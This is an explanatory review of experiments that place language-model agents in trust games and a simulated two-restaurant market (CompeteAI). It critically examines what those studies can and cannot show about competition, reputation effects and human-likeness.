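# Trust and competition among language-model agents: what the experiments measured and what they cannot show

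## What does it mean to say that language-model agents trust or compete?

A language-model agent is a language model, such as GPT-4, to which a program gives a role, some information and a set of allowed actions. The program then carries out the model's written answer as a decision. Since 2022 researchers have put such agents into the games and markets that economists use to study people, and many report that the agents behave much as people do. Two studies are especially well known. *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 run two rival restaurants in a simulated town. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had models play 53 invented people who decide how much money to entrust to a stranger.

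The work began with classic laboratory games. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, used GPT models to simulate samples of participants in experiments such as the ultimatum game. In that game, one player offers a share of a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave GPT-3 simple choices about dividing money. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, then moved from single decisions to repeated ones and had three GPT models play 144 different two-player games.

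### How an agent experiment runs

Akata and colleagues use a simple procedure. A program turns the payoff table into a few sentences of rules, adds the record of earlier rounds and a question about which option the player chooses, and sends the text to the model. The model answers with a letter, F or J. A second model plays the other side in the same way. The program looks up the pair of letters in the payoff table, adds both choices and scores to the record, and sends the next prompt. The game ends after ten rounds. The options have neutral labels because a word like "betray" might influence the model's choice.

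Other experiments need extra steps to turn a model's text into a move. In the study by Xie and colleagues, agents write out their beliefs, desires and intentions before naming a sum of money. Some of the sums are impossible, so the researchers report how often each model stays within the $10 it has. Aher and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigns to each permitted answer. They reworded their prompts until nearly all the probability fell on permitted answers, and only then looked at the outcomes, which guards against adjusting the wording until the hoped-for result appears.

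In these set-ups the model keeps no memory between rounds. An agent's only information about earlier rounds is what the program writes into the prompt, and this differs between studies. Akata and colleagues supply every earlier move. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, clear the conversation each round and supply the average amount the partner has returned so far and the number of rounds left. An agent that retaliates after one betrayal when given the full record may not be able to detect that betrayal from an average.

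Researchers also choose the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Akata and colleagues set it to 0, which makes answers to the same prompt nearly identical. Xie and colleagues set it to 1 to get more varied decisions. A hundred answers at temperature 1 still come from one system, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that this randomness falls short of the variety among human subjects.

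### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the trust game in 1995 under the name "investment game". Two anonymous players start with $10 each. The sender passes on some amount, $N, and the experimenter triples it, so the receiver gets $3N. The receiver then returns $R, which can be anything from nothing to the full $3N. No contract binds the receiver, and the two never play again. The sender ends with 10 − N + R dollars and the receiver with 10 + 3N − R.

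| Sender gives | Receiver returns nothing | Receiver returns half of the tripled sum |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | sender $10, receiver $10 | sender $10, receiver $10 |
| $5 | sender $5, receiver $25 | sender $12.50, receiver $17.50 |
| $10 | sender $0, receiver $40 | sender $15, receiver $25 |

Each dollar sent adds two dollars to the pair's total, so together they do best when the sender gives everything. But two players who care only about their own money exchange nothing. This follows from backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. The receiver decides last, so returning money only reduces the receiver's own total, and a selfish receiver returns $0 whatever N was. A sender who anticipates this expects to finish with 10 − N dollars, which is largest when N is zero.

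Repeating the game for ten rounds makes no difference if both players know that the tenth is the last. Nobody repays in round ten, so repaying in round nine earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Li and colleagues note that a game that could end after any round has a broader set of equilibria, including some that support trust and repayment.

Most senders in the original experiment didn't play the selfish solution. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of 32 gave something, and the average gift was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $0 or $1 and 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, senders lost about 50 cents.

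Later experiments support the figure of about half. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, averaged 84 replications from 29 countries and found that senders gave 51% of their money and receivers returned 37% of what they could have returned. When the experimenter triples the transfer, a sender breaks even if the receiver returns a third of the tripled amount, so at these averages senders roughly broke even. But the averages of individual studies ranged from 9% to 89%, and differences in procedure, such as the size of the stakes and whether the receiver also started with money, accounted for about 40% of the variation in the amounts sent. The published version, *Trust games* (2011), covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and finds that playing against a simulated partner also affects how much people send. Because the figure of half depends on such conditions, a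 study of agents needs a comparison with human players who faced the same rules.

Not all of the money sent in a trust game reflects trust, because some people would give to a stranger anyway. Economists estimate how much they would give with a dictator game, in which the sender makes the same transfer but the receiver cannot repay. In the human data that Xie and colleagues use for comparison, from a 2004 experiment by James Cox, people sent an average of $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game. Only the $2.40 difference depends on the prospect of repayment. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated Cox's design online with US participants and again found that senders give less when receivers cannot repay.

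### Best responses, equilibria and scripts

A best response is the action that pays a player the most, given what the other players do or what the player believes they will do. Li and colleagues replaced the human receiver with a program that returns a fixed share of what it gets. The sender's best response is to give all $10 if the program returns half, which brings back $15, and to give $0 if the program returns nothing.

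A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 8 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (10 against 8, or 5 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would be better off cooperating. In the trust game, the equilibrium found by backward induction is to send nothing and return nothing. Sending nothing is a good choice only against a partner who also plays the equilibrium, and a sender who gives $0 to the program that returns half forgoes $5 a round.

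A social script is a familiar pattern of behaviour, learned from text, that a model follows when cues in the prompt trigger it, whether or not it suits the incentives. Horton and colleagues describe a bad student of game theory who has memorised "defect, defect" as the answer to the prisoner's dilemma. If the lone defector's prize in the example above were cut from 10 points to 6, cooperating would become the best response to a partner who cooperates, but a student who knows only the phrase would still defect. Scripts can also be kind, and splitting money evenly is probably the most common of them.

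Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by working out how one's own payoff depends on others' incentives and what they will do. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three parts that researchers can test separately: having a clear desire, forming a belief about what the other player will do, and taking the action with the highest expected value given both. For example, a sender who wants money might believe that the receiver will return half of the tripled sum with probability q and otherwise return nothing. Sending $10 would bring back 15q dollars on average, so the sender should send it only if q is above two thirds. If the experimenter only doubles the transfer, half of the total is $10, and sending can at best break even. A strategic sender therefore responds to changes in q or the multiplier, while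 a sender following the fifty-fifty script gives $5 every time.

### Three readings of the same five dollars

Suppose an agent in a trust game has $10 and sends $5 to the receiver. One researcher concludes that the agent can stand in for a person, since people send about that much. Another concludes that the model has a trusting disposition, and a third concludes that it judged the receiver likely to repay. These are different claims, and any of them can be true without the others. An agent that solved every game by backward induction would reason well but be a poor substitute for people who send half.

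The stand-in claim is about humans. Horton and colleagues make the fullest case for it. They argue that models have absorbed so much human writing, including the social-science literature, that economists can use them to try out experiments cheaply before recruiting anyone. (Horton advises Anthropic, a company that makes such models, and all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which hosts their simulation tools.) They say the results still need to be confirmed with real people. Testing the claim therefore requires human data from the same task, preferably one that could not have been in the model's training data, because the model may otherwise repeat published findings. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) makes a close comparison of this kind for experiments in operations management. Its prompts follow the original participants' instructions, and it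 simulates the same number of participants over the same rounds.

A simulation needs to reproduce the variation in human behaviour as well as the average. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) warns that simulations without human inconsistency may exaggerate how readily a group settles into equilibrium. Aher and colleagues found a related problem when they asked simulated participants for obscure quantities. With the newer models, most participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), models in economic games divide money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often in versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

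The disposition claim is about the model itself, so testing it requires no human data. The behaviour should stay the same under changes that ought not to matter. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and cooperated ever after, and GPT-4 never cooperated again. The result held when they reordered the options, relabelled them, and paid in points, dollars or coins, which is decent evidence of a disposition. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round three, so its refusal to forgive depended on how its partner was described. Behaviour also depends on instructions about character. Horton and colleagues found that an agent told to care only about equity chooses equal splits, which shows that the model follows instructions. Choices made without any such instruction are better evidence about the model,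 and in that condition some models maximised the total payout while others leaned towards selfishness.

A single pattern of play is seldom enough to support the reasoning claim. GPT-4's persistent defection looks like a grudge, but it is also the choice that backward induction leads to when both players know there are ten rounds. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the incentives or the partner and see whether the model's choice changes too. The model's written explanations are of limited help. Li and colleagues quote OpenAI's o1-mini correctly working out the selfish solution to "this one-shot game" and deciding to send nothing, but the game lasted ten rounds.

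Another check is whether a model acts on its stated beliefs. In 2023 Fan and colleagues found that even models as strong as GPT-4 could form a belief about the other player and then overlook or alter it when choosing. Newer models do much better, at least in small games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini lowered its expected payoff by departing from its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of trials when players had two actions to choose from, and in 28.1% when they had three.

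The strongest current models can almost certainly find best responses. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested models on 50 games played for chips and solved 27 of them exactly. In the solved games, 99.1% of the decisions by OpenAI's gpt-6-astra were as good as any available move against equilibrium play. Working out how a particular opponent plays is a separate skill, and *GENSTRAT* found that reasoning about the opponent did not yet help in single-deal play.

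Researchers often move between the three claims without saying so. Xie and colleagues measure dollars sent, take the agents' written reasons as a sign of some rationality, and conclude that GPT-4 agents could simulate human trust. Zhao and colleagues report that their restaurant agents' behaviour fits theories of how firms compete. A manager agent that copies its rival's best idea would fit those theories whether it was imitating human managers, repeating business advice from its training text, or calculating that copying would win customers.

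## How did CompeteAI make two restaurants compete, and what did it find?

CompeteAI simulates a town with two restaurants and 50 customers, all played by GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues posted the study in October 2023, revised it heavily in June 2024, and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Most earlier research on groups of language-model agents had looked at cooperation, and an existing simulation of rival firms dealt mainly with prices. In CompeteAI, restaurant managers can change the food, staff and advertising as well as the prices.

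In the 2023 version, Zhao and colleagues gave the town 14 customers, who all chose for themselves, and set no fixed end date. In the 2024 version, they used 50 customers, put some of them into groups, and ran the town for 15 days.

### The rules of the town

The restaurants are one application of a general plan for simulating competition. Competitors offer a service, judges choose between them and give feedback, and the competitors adjust their service before the next round. Constraints limit what both sides can do. In a simulated election, the judges would be voters, and one constraint would be that each person gets one vote.

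The town has two competing restaurants and customers who judge them. Customers cannot cook, and each must eat one meal a day at one of the restaurants. The total number of meals sold is the same every day, so a restaurant can gain customers only by taking them from the other. Each restaurant starts with a sum of money and must pay for its premises daily. A run ends early if a restaurant quits.

All the agents use gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues don't give the starting money, the rent or the temperature setting, so anyone rebuilding the town would have to look for them in the published code.

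### A day at the restaurant

At the start of each day, the program sends each of the two manager agents its restaurant's recent income, expenses and customer numbers, along with the comments customers left the day before. It also sends the rival's menu, customer numbers and comments from the previous day. Each agent then writes an analysis and a plan for the coming day.

The program then takes the agent through its business one part at a time, with a separate prompt for each. The manager can:

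- change the restaurant's name
- add, delete or modify dishes, including their price, ingredient cost and description
- hire or fire chefs and adjust their salaries
- rewrite the advertisement

Each answer has to follow a fixed format so that the restaurant software can carry it out. A manager may not take certain actions, such as training the chefs or communicating with them. At the end, the agent summarises what it did, and the program stores the summary for later planning.

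In the notes to their code, Zhao and colleagues explain that the agents needed a new prompt before each management task because they could not complete the tasks when the program only listed them at the start.

### A day as a customer

Every customer has a permanent profile that covers income, favourite food, health, dietary restrictions and personality. These are five of the 50:

| Customer | Income | Favourite food | Health and diet | Personality |
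|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katie | $5,000 (very poor) | vegan dishes | healthy | compassionate |
| Quincy | $6,400 (poor) | fast food | overweight, low calorie | easygoing |
| David | $10,000 (middle class) | breakfast foods | high blood pressure, low sodium | cheerful |
| Zach | $12,200 (affluent) | French cuisine | gluten sensitivity, gluten-free | connoisseur |
| Umar | $12,500 (affluent) | grilled seafood | high cholesterol, low cholesterol | discerning |

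For each restaurant, the program shows every customer the name, average customer score, advertisement, menu and last ten comments. The customer agent then chooses a restaurant and dishes, and gives a reason for the choice.

The agents can't taste food, so the program gives the customer a score for each dish and explains that 1 is excellent. A fixed formula computes the score from the ingredient cost, the price and the chef's salary. The customer then describes how the meal felt, and some customers also leave a rating and a comment. The prompt for these reviews tells the agent "don't just praise" and asks for a negative review if the experience was bad. Other customers see the comments, which also appear in the managers' reports.

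Ten customers are individuals. The others belong to 15 groups of two to four people: four families, four sets of colleagues, three couples and four sets of friends. Zhao and colleagues gave each member a role and described the relationships within each group. For example, William's family is tense, while Wade, Ivy and their daughter Emma are very poor but close. Yasmine supervises Eve at work, and both are short of money.

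Before a group eats, its members discuss where to go. They speak in a set order, each can say what they need, and the majority decides. After the meal, the program combines their comments into a single review. Eight of the 15 groups are pairs, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain what happens when a pair disagrees. One customer, Iris, has a profile but appears neither in a group nor among the ten individuals in the results.

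### The runs

Zhao and colleagues ran the town nine times with individual customers and six times with groups. They report average OpenAI fees of $50 per individual run and $90 per group run, or about $990 in total, and say they didn't run more because of the expense.

CompeteAI doesn't say whether all 50 customers ate alone in the nine individual runs. That seems likely, because its chart of one lopsided run shows a single restaurant with nearly the whole market, on a scale that goes up to 50 customers.

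For most of the behaviours it describes, CompeteAI reports the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred. With so few runs, the percentages are easier to read as counts. For example, 66.7% of individual runs is six out of nine, and 16.7% of group runs is one out of six.

### Copying and standing out

In all 15 runs, the managers differentiated (offered something the rival lacked) and imitated (adopted something that worked for the rival). Zhao and colleagues take both ideas from the literature on business strategy, where Michael Porter's work is the standard reference for differentiation.

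The main example comes from a run in which American Aroma competed with Stars & Stripes Diner. On day 2 American Aroma added two dishes made with local ingredients, aimed at health-conscious customers, and it drew many of them over the next two days. The manager of Stars & Stripes called the rival's local ingredients "a clear advantage" and planned to introduce some too. On day 4 the diner updated several dishes accordingly.

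On day 5 Stars & Stripes introduced the "Stars & Stripes Fusion Bowl", a dish meant to offer customers a more customised meal. American Aroma responded with an "American Fusion Bowl". For the rest of the run, each manager kept looking for new selling points while copying the other's successful ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such an advantage lasts only until the rival copies it, so a restaurant has to keep finding new ones.

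CompeteAI also measured how similar the two menus were each day and averaged this over all the runs. The similarity stayed at around 36% throughout. The paper describes this as a dynamic equilibrium, in which new dishes make the menus less alike about as fast as copying makes them more alike. It does not explain how similarity was calculated, so it is hard to tell whether 36% is high.

Zhao and colleagues described another case of copying in the 2023 version. One manager noticed that its competitor served French wine, café au lait and vegetarian-friendly dishes, and proposed adding French coffee, wine and at least one more vegetarian dish. They also reported that the restaurants' prices converged, and that managers came up with package deals and discounts although neither the prompts nor the list of allowed actions mentioned them. Price convergence and discounts are not among the main findings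 of the 2024 version.

### Responding to customers

In every run, managers also adapted to what customers wanted, which they learned from customers' comments. Zhao and colleagues report that managers added a "Vegan Delight Salad" for vegetarians, a sugar-free version of a berry parfait for diabetics, a grilled seafood platter for seafood lovers, and a "Classic American Burger" for people who wanted burgers. One manager noticed a general interest in health and created a "Local Favorites" section on the menu.

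In the written analyses behind these decisions, an agent usually began with the trend in customer numbers, the feedback on its dishes and its rival's latest moves, then considered whether its strategy was working and where it stood in the market. American Aroma's manager, for example, observed that customers and income were growing, that dish scores had slipped a little at times, and that diners praised the rival's barbecue ribs and Fusion Bowl. Zhao and colleagues take such passages as evidence that the agents can understand a competitive situation and adjust to it.

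### Why customers chose a restaurant

Every customer agent had to give a reason for its choice, and Zhao and colleagues sorted these reasons into six types and counted them. "Core needs" covers taste and dietary restrictions. "Reputation" covers high scores or good comments from others, and "brand loyalty" covers the customer's own earlier visits.

| Reason for the choice | Individuals (%) | Groups (%) |
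|---|---|---|
| Core needs | 37.03 | 27.56 |
| Reputation | 29.42 | 10.71 |
| Signature dish | 18.14 | 22.43 |
| Trying something new | 7.18 | 14.93 |
| Brand loyalty | 4.63 | 16.89 |
| Affordability | 3.60 | 7.48 |

Individual customers and groups both cited core needs most often as their reason for choosing a restaurant. Individuals cited reputation nearly three times as often as groups did, while groups cited wanting to try something new about twice as often as individuals. Zhao and colleagues draw on these two differences to explain why some runs ended with one dominant restaurant. The table also shows that groups cited loyalty to a restaurant they already knew more than three times as often as individuals did, a difference the paper does not discuss.

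Price mattered little to anyone, even though the profiles include 16 customers whom Zhao and colleagues label poor or very poor.

### When one restaurant took nearly everything

In the Matthew effect, an early advantage brings further advantage. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a run in which most customers chose the same restaurant on day 1, partly because it was affordable and had a varied menu. They liked the food and gave it an average score of 7.2. The other restaurant had fewer customers and therefore fewer comments. Those comments were mixed, and its average score was 6.0.

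On day 2 the leader's higher score, better comments and revised menu kept its existing customers and attracted new ones. This repeated daily until the leader had almost the entire market. Zhao and colleagues describe two feedback loops. Good scores and comments build a reputation that attracts more customers, and the manager learns more about what to improve from the additional comments. The weaker restaurant lacks both advantages, and few customers are there to notice when its manager makes a good change.

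Zhao and colleagues call a run "winner-take-all" if, after five days of competition, one restaurant has more than 80% of the customers and keeps that share until day 15. In a town of 50, that means at least 41 customers every day. Six of the nine individual runs met this definition, but only one of the six group runs did. They report the same percentages, 66.7% and 16.7%, for the Matthew effect, so in their figures a run counts as showing the effect only if one restaurant ends up dominant.

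CompeteAI attributes the difference to the reasons that groups gave. One group member said that trying something new was appealing and that American Aroma had a few dishes worth a look. On this account, such visits interrupt the loop that keeps a leading restaurant ahead, because they give the weaker restaurant a chance to show its food, collect feedback and improve, and the visitors may recommend it in their comments.

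### Better dishes

In 13 of the 15 runs, at least one restaurant's average dish score improved over time. Between day 1 and day 15, the average score rose by 0.26 for one restaurant and 0.22 for the other. These increases are large, since a score of 1 counts as excellent and the chart of average scores runs only from 0.60 to 0.85.

In its notes, one manager planned to achieve this by gradually spending more on the ingredients of its popular dishes while keeping the ratio of cost to price reasonable for customers. Zhao and colleagues call competition "the key factor" in the improvement. They argue that customers with a choice force a restaurant to improve its service, and that having a rival pushes each manager to raise its standards.

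### Conclusions and admitted limits

Zhao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents can simulate a competitive environment and that the results agree with established theories of markets and society. They hope researchers will use such simulations to discover new social and economic rules, although they suspect that GPT-4 had already memorised the theories its behaviour matched. They also apply the Matthew effect to the AI industry, where a few models could come to dominate if early success brings them more users and feedback. They suggest that developers design training and feedback so that newer or smaller models have a chance to catch up.

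Zhao and colleagues wrote that researchers must check rigorously how closely the agents' behaviour matches people's. In the 2023 version, they added that this would require working with restaurants and experts in the field. The 2024 study compares the agents' behaviour with published theories and includes no records from real restaurants or diners.

CompeteAI lists three other limits. Restrictions on GPT-4 use kept the number of restaurants and customers small. The agents worked only with text, whereas real customers also respond to what they see and hear. All the results come from one version of one model, so a later version might behave differently.

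The experiment has since become difficult to repeat exactly. *Deprecation notice*, an announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, listed gpt-4-0613 among the models that the company would shut down on October 23, 2026. After a shutdown, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard service, but OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using it by arranging dedicated capacity.

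## Did competition cause what CompeteAI observed?

All 15 runs of CompeteAI had two restaurants, customers who had to eat at one of them, and managers who received each other's menus every day. Zhao and colleagues never removed the rival, the ratings or the exchange of menus for comparison. Their results therefore show what GPT-4 agents did under these conditions, but not whether competition was the reason. Every main finding has at least one other plausible explanation, and simple arithmetic on the published figures can test some of these explanations.

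### Would the dishes have improved anyway?

The finding that competition improved the food depends on the dish score, which the program calculates with a formula:

s = 0.5 × (c / p) + 0.5 × (f / 5000)

Here c is the cost of a dish's ingredients, p is its price and f is the chef's salary. Suppose the ingredients cost $4, the dish sells for $10 and the chef earns $3,000. The score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.50. If the manager raises the chef's salary to $4,000, the score rises to 0.60. The formula doesn't include anything about the other restaurant, so a manager with no rival would get the same increase from the same raise.

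Under the formula, a discount also counts as better food, since cutting the price from $10 to $8 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.55. Doubling both the ingredient cost and the price leaves the score unchanged. If the chef earns $5,000, a dish scores a perfect 1 only when the restaurant sells it for what the ingredients cost. The score measures how much a restaurant spends relative to what it charges. Competition could well affect that, since rivals often reduce each other's profit margins, but managers may have other reasons to spend more.

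The daily routine may have led managers to improve their restaurants. The program prompts every manager about the chef and the menu each day, whether or not anything needs changing, and passes on customers' complaints. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of business advice, and a manager in this position might well hire a better chef and buy better ingredients even without a competitor. Managers may also have started cautiously and spent more once money came in.

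Customers' ratings don't provide an independent check because they partly depend on the dish scores. A customer agent sees the dish score first, and GPT-4 then generates the rating from that formula-produced score and the customer's profile. Ratings and dish scores use different scales, and the paper gives no rule for converting one into the other.

At least one restaurant's average dish score rose in 13 of the 15 runs, but this is weak evidence of improvement because each run has two restaurants and therefore two chances to count as a success. If each score were as likely to rise as to fall, independently of the other, at least one would rise in a given run with probability 0.75, and in 13 or more of the 15 runs with probability about 0.24.

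That calculation treats the two restaurants as independent, which they may not be. If copying made their scores always rise or fall together, at least one would rise in only half of all runs, and 13 successes would have a probability of only about 0.004. The count of 13 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the two scores moved together.

The average increases are better evidence. If scores were drifting at random, rises and falls would roughly cancel out, but the averages went up by 0.26 for one restaurant and 0.22 for the other. These increases are substantial. In the example above, a manager could raise the score by 0.26 by increasing the chef's salary from $3,000 to $4,600 and spending $6 instead of $4 on ingredients for a $10 dish. The managers very probably spent more or charged less as the runs went on, but without figures for each run, we can't tell whether a few large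 increases account for most of the average.

The averages can't show that the rival restaurant caused the rise in dish scores. Zhao and colleagues call competition "the key factor", but they had no runs with only one restaurant for comparison. Such a run would be especially informative in this town because customers cannot stay at home. A lone restaurant would have every customer however bad its food was, so a manager who cared only about profit would have no reason to improve it. If dish scores rose anyway, something other than competition would have to explain the rise, such as the prompts or the model's tendencies. The reported cost of a run with individual customers was $50, so nine single-restaurant runs would have cost about $450.

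### Did groups prevent one restaurant from dominating?

One restaurant came to dominate in six of the nine runs with individual customers and in one of the six runs with groups. The difference looks large, but there were few runs. If the seven dominated runs were distributed at random among all fifteen, a split at least as improbable as this one would occur about 12% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test), so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

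If one more of the nine individual runs had ended in dominance, for a total of seven, the probability would have been about 4%, below the 5% threshold that researchers commonly use. If the true rates of dominance are two in three and one in six, an experimenter would need roughly 18 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of getting below that threshold. Those 36 runs would cost about $2,500 at the reported fees.

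Even a clear difference would leave the cause uncertain, because putting customers into groups changed several things at once. Group members talked before choosing, the majority decided for everyone, and the program merged their comments into one review. With 15 groups and ten individuals, the town had at most 25 reviews a day instead of 50. Fewer reviews could weaken a leader's advantage even if groups had no particular preference for novelty.

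Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that groups like to try new things and care less about reputation, and the agents' stated reasons for their choices support this. But groups also cited loyalty much more often, which ought to protect a leader, so the same set of reasons could have explained the opposite result.

### Was there a Matthew effect?

CompeteAI counts a run as showing the Matthew effect only if one restaurant ends up dominant. It does not measure the effect separately from that outcome, even though the Matthew effect is a claim about how the outcome comes about.

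A restaurant can dominate even if its early lead doesn't help it. Suppose customers ignore ratings and comments, and each of the 50 independently has a 90% chance of choosing the better restaurant each day. That restaurant will have at least 41 customers, the threshold for dominance, on about 97.5% of days. It will meet the threshold on all ten days from day 6 to day 15 in about 78% of runs, which is more often than in CompeteAI.

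Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) propose a more careful version of this comparison in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. A researcher would first record how often the language-model agents choose each option, then replace them with simple agents that choose each option at the same rates but never respond to one another. If the overall pattern stays the same within a margin set in advance, interaction between the agents probably didn't produce it. The review does not test this method on a real simulation.

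Agreement as strong as 90% is plausible here because every customer runs on the same model. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona", giving typical answers with too little variety. In one of their examples, players had to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's most common answers matched those of human players, but it gave the less common ones much too rarely. In another example, agents with different personas took surprisingly similar routes in a simulated evacuation. The 50 customers may therefore choose restaurants in similar ways even though their profiles differ.

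The managers are GPT-4 as well, so the model writes advertisements and menus that other copies of it then judge. If GPT-4 prefers a certain kind of menu, nearly all the customers may share that preference. In the paper's example, most customers chose the same restaurant on day 1, before anyone had eaten there or left a comment, so reputation did not create its lead.

Reputation may still have mattered afterwards, since individual customers often gave it as their reason. But Zhao and colleagues report that the leading restaurant also had better dishes from the start, which would attract customers with or without a Matthew effect. To separate the effect of reputation from that of quality, an experimenter needs to vary what customers know about each other's choices while keeping the products the same.

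Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where more than 14,000 participants could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some participants to see only the names of the songs and bands, and others to also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

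The participants who saw download counts belonged to one of eight "worlds". Each world offered the same songs and began with no downloads, and people saw only the counts from their own world. Downloads were more unequal in these worlds than among participants who chose without seeing counts, so seeing other people's choices made popular songs more popular. Different songs also did well in different worlds. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere.

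The songs were identical in every world, so their quality could not explain why a song succeeded in one and failed in another. CompeteAI has no equivalent comparison. Managers write new menus in each run, so the same restaurant never competes in two runs. Customers see ratings in every run, so the runs don't show how often one restaurant would dominate without ratings.

### Copying a menu that the program supplies

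CompeteAI's managers receive information every day about what a rival serves and how its customers like it. A real restaurant owner would have to find this out, and might not bother. The study shows that GPT-4 can use this information. In one run, a manager praised its rival's local ingredients and then introduced some itself, which is decent evidence of copying in that run.

The claim that copying happened in every run is much weaker, because similar dishes can also appear by coincidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that two restaurants with the same cuisine and starting money will naturally have similar menus. The same model also writes both menus. If each manager had a one-in-five chance each day of adding a dish that happened to resemble one of its rival's, the probability of at least one such match in a town between day 2 and day 15 would be 99.8%. The claim of differentiation has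 the same problem, since almost any new dish differs from something on the other menu.

The average menu similarity of 36% could help show whether restaurants copied each other if there were a baseline to compare it with. The original team could get one without new runs, because the code saves the results of each run. They could measure how similar a restaurant's menu is to menus from other runs, whose managers never saw it. If those menus are also about 36% alike, the figure probably reflects how GPT-4 writes menus for this kind of restaurant. A clearly higher similarity within the same town would suggest copying.

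The similarity could have stayed at 36% because copying and differentiation balanced each other, as CompeteAI suggests, or because neither had any effect on it.

The additions managers made for particular customers are easier to explain. A manager that adds a vegan salad after reading that diners want vegetarian food is responding to feedback. It could do the same in a town with one restaurant, so the finding is more about customers' comments than about competition.

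### Why a match with theory is weak evidence

CompeteAI presents its results as agreeing with established theories. It lists six phenomena, names a theory for each and gives the share of runs in which each phenomenon occurred. Four occurred in every run. A match like this supports a theory only if some other result would have counted against the theory, and such a result is hard to think of here.

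The ideas about competition used in CompeteAI could explain any result for menu similarity. If the menus had become more alike, this would have been read as managers imitating each other, and if they had become less alike, as managers differentiating. They stayed about equally alike, and Zhao and colleagues called this a dynamic equilibrium. The same problem applies to quality, since a fall in dish scores could have been explained as cost-cutting under competitive pressure.

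CompeteAI also changed how it classified imitation among the managers. The 2023 version described it as consistent with social learning theory, which concerns how people learn by observing others, while the 2024 version listed it under market competition. Either label may be reasonable, but the fact that the same result could be placed under both suggests that neither theory made a very specific prediction about it.

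Different causes can also produce the same overall pattern, a problem that modellers call equifinality. Taillandier and colleagues argue that the problem is worse with language models. In a traditional simulation, researchers write the agents' decision rules and can inspect them or rule some out. A language model's rules are hidden in its weights, so a simulation can produce a realistic overall pattern for the wrong reasons, with no obvious sign of the error. The model may even have been trained on the theory that its behaviour is supposed to confirm, as the CompeteAI team suspected.

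Many other simulations have the same weakness. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 studies that use groups of language-model agents to simulate social behaviour. One of its six criteria is that studies making claims about human society should compare their results with data from real people instead of an idealised theory. Only 36% of the studies that gave enough information to judge met this criterion, and 39% of those on markets and prices did. About half of the prompts contained constraints that determined the outcome in advance. When the audit team repeated five well-known kinds of experiment under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

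The audit usefully distinguishes giving participants information from giving them instructions. In a study of anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences people's estimates, the researcher has to show participants the number, but telling them to pay attention to it would spoil the test. By that standard, a researcher can legitimately give a restaurant manager the rival's menu to find out what managers do with it, but it is a problem if the researcher then concludes that competition makes managers seek out and copy their rivals' ideas.

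### The case for an exploratory study

In fairness, CompeteAI was an early attempt to build something new. Zhao and colleagues describe their general plan as a testbed for studying competition and the study itself as an "initial exploration". A working town where two managers run a business for 15 days, and whose code others can change, is useful even if the first results are uncertain.

Exploratory simulations can also suggest ideas worth testing. Wu and colleagues argue that this is the main purpose of social simulation, rather than replicating society exactly. A good example is the idea that dining in groups makes it harder for one restaurant to dominate. It is specific and not obvious, and researchers could test it with real diners.

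But Taillandier and colleagues consider exploration defensible only if the pattern holds up across repeated runs, reworded prompts and different models, and if some evidence could prove it wrong. CompeteAI has repeated runs, but they all use gpt-4-0613. The paper also goes beyond suggesting an idea when it makes the causal claim that competition was the key factor in improving the food.

Such statements can lose their qualifications as others repeat them. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on agents, sums up CompeteAI in a sentence that lists imitation, differentiation, the Matthew effect and better products. The sentence omits that the results came from 15 runs, with no one-restaurant runs for comparison.

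### Which control runs would settle the questions?

Most of the missing comparisons would need only small changes to the town. The table gives one for each main finding.

| Finding | Control run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition improves dishes | One restaurant serves all 50 customers, with the same daily prompts and customer comments | Dish scores rise less without a rival |
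| An early lead brings more customers | Many towns start with the same two menus, and half of them hide ratings and comments | Dominance is more common, and the winner varies more, in towns that show ratings |
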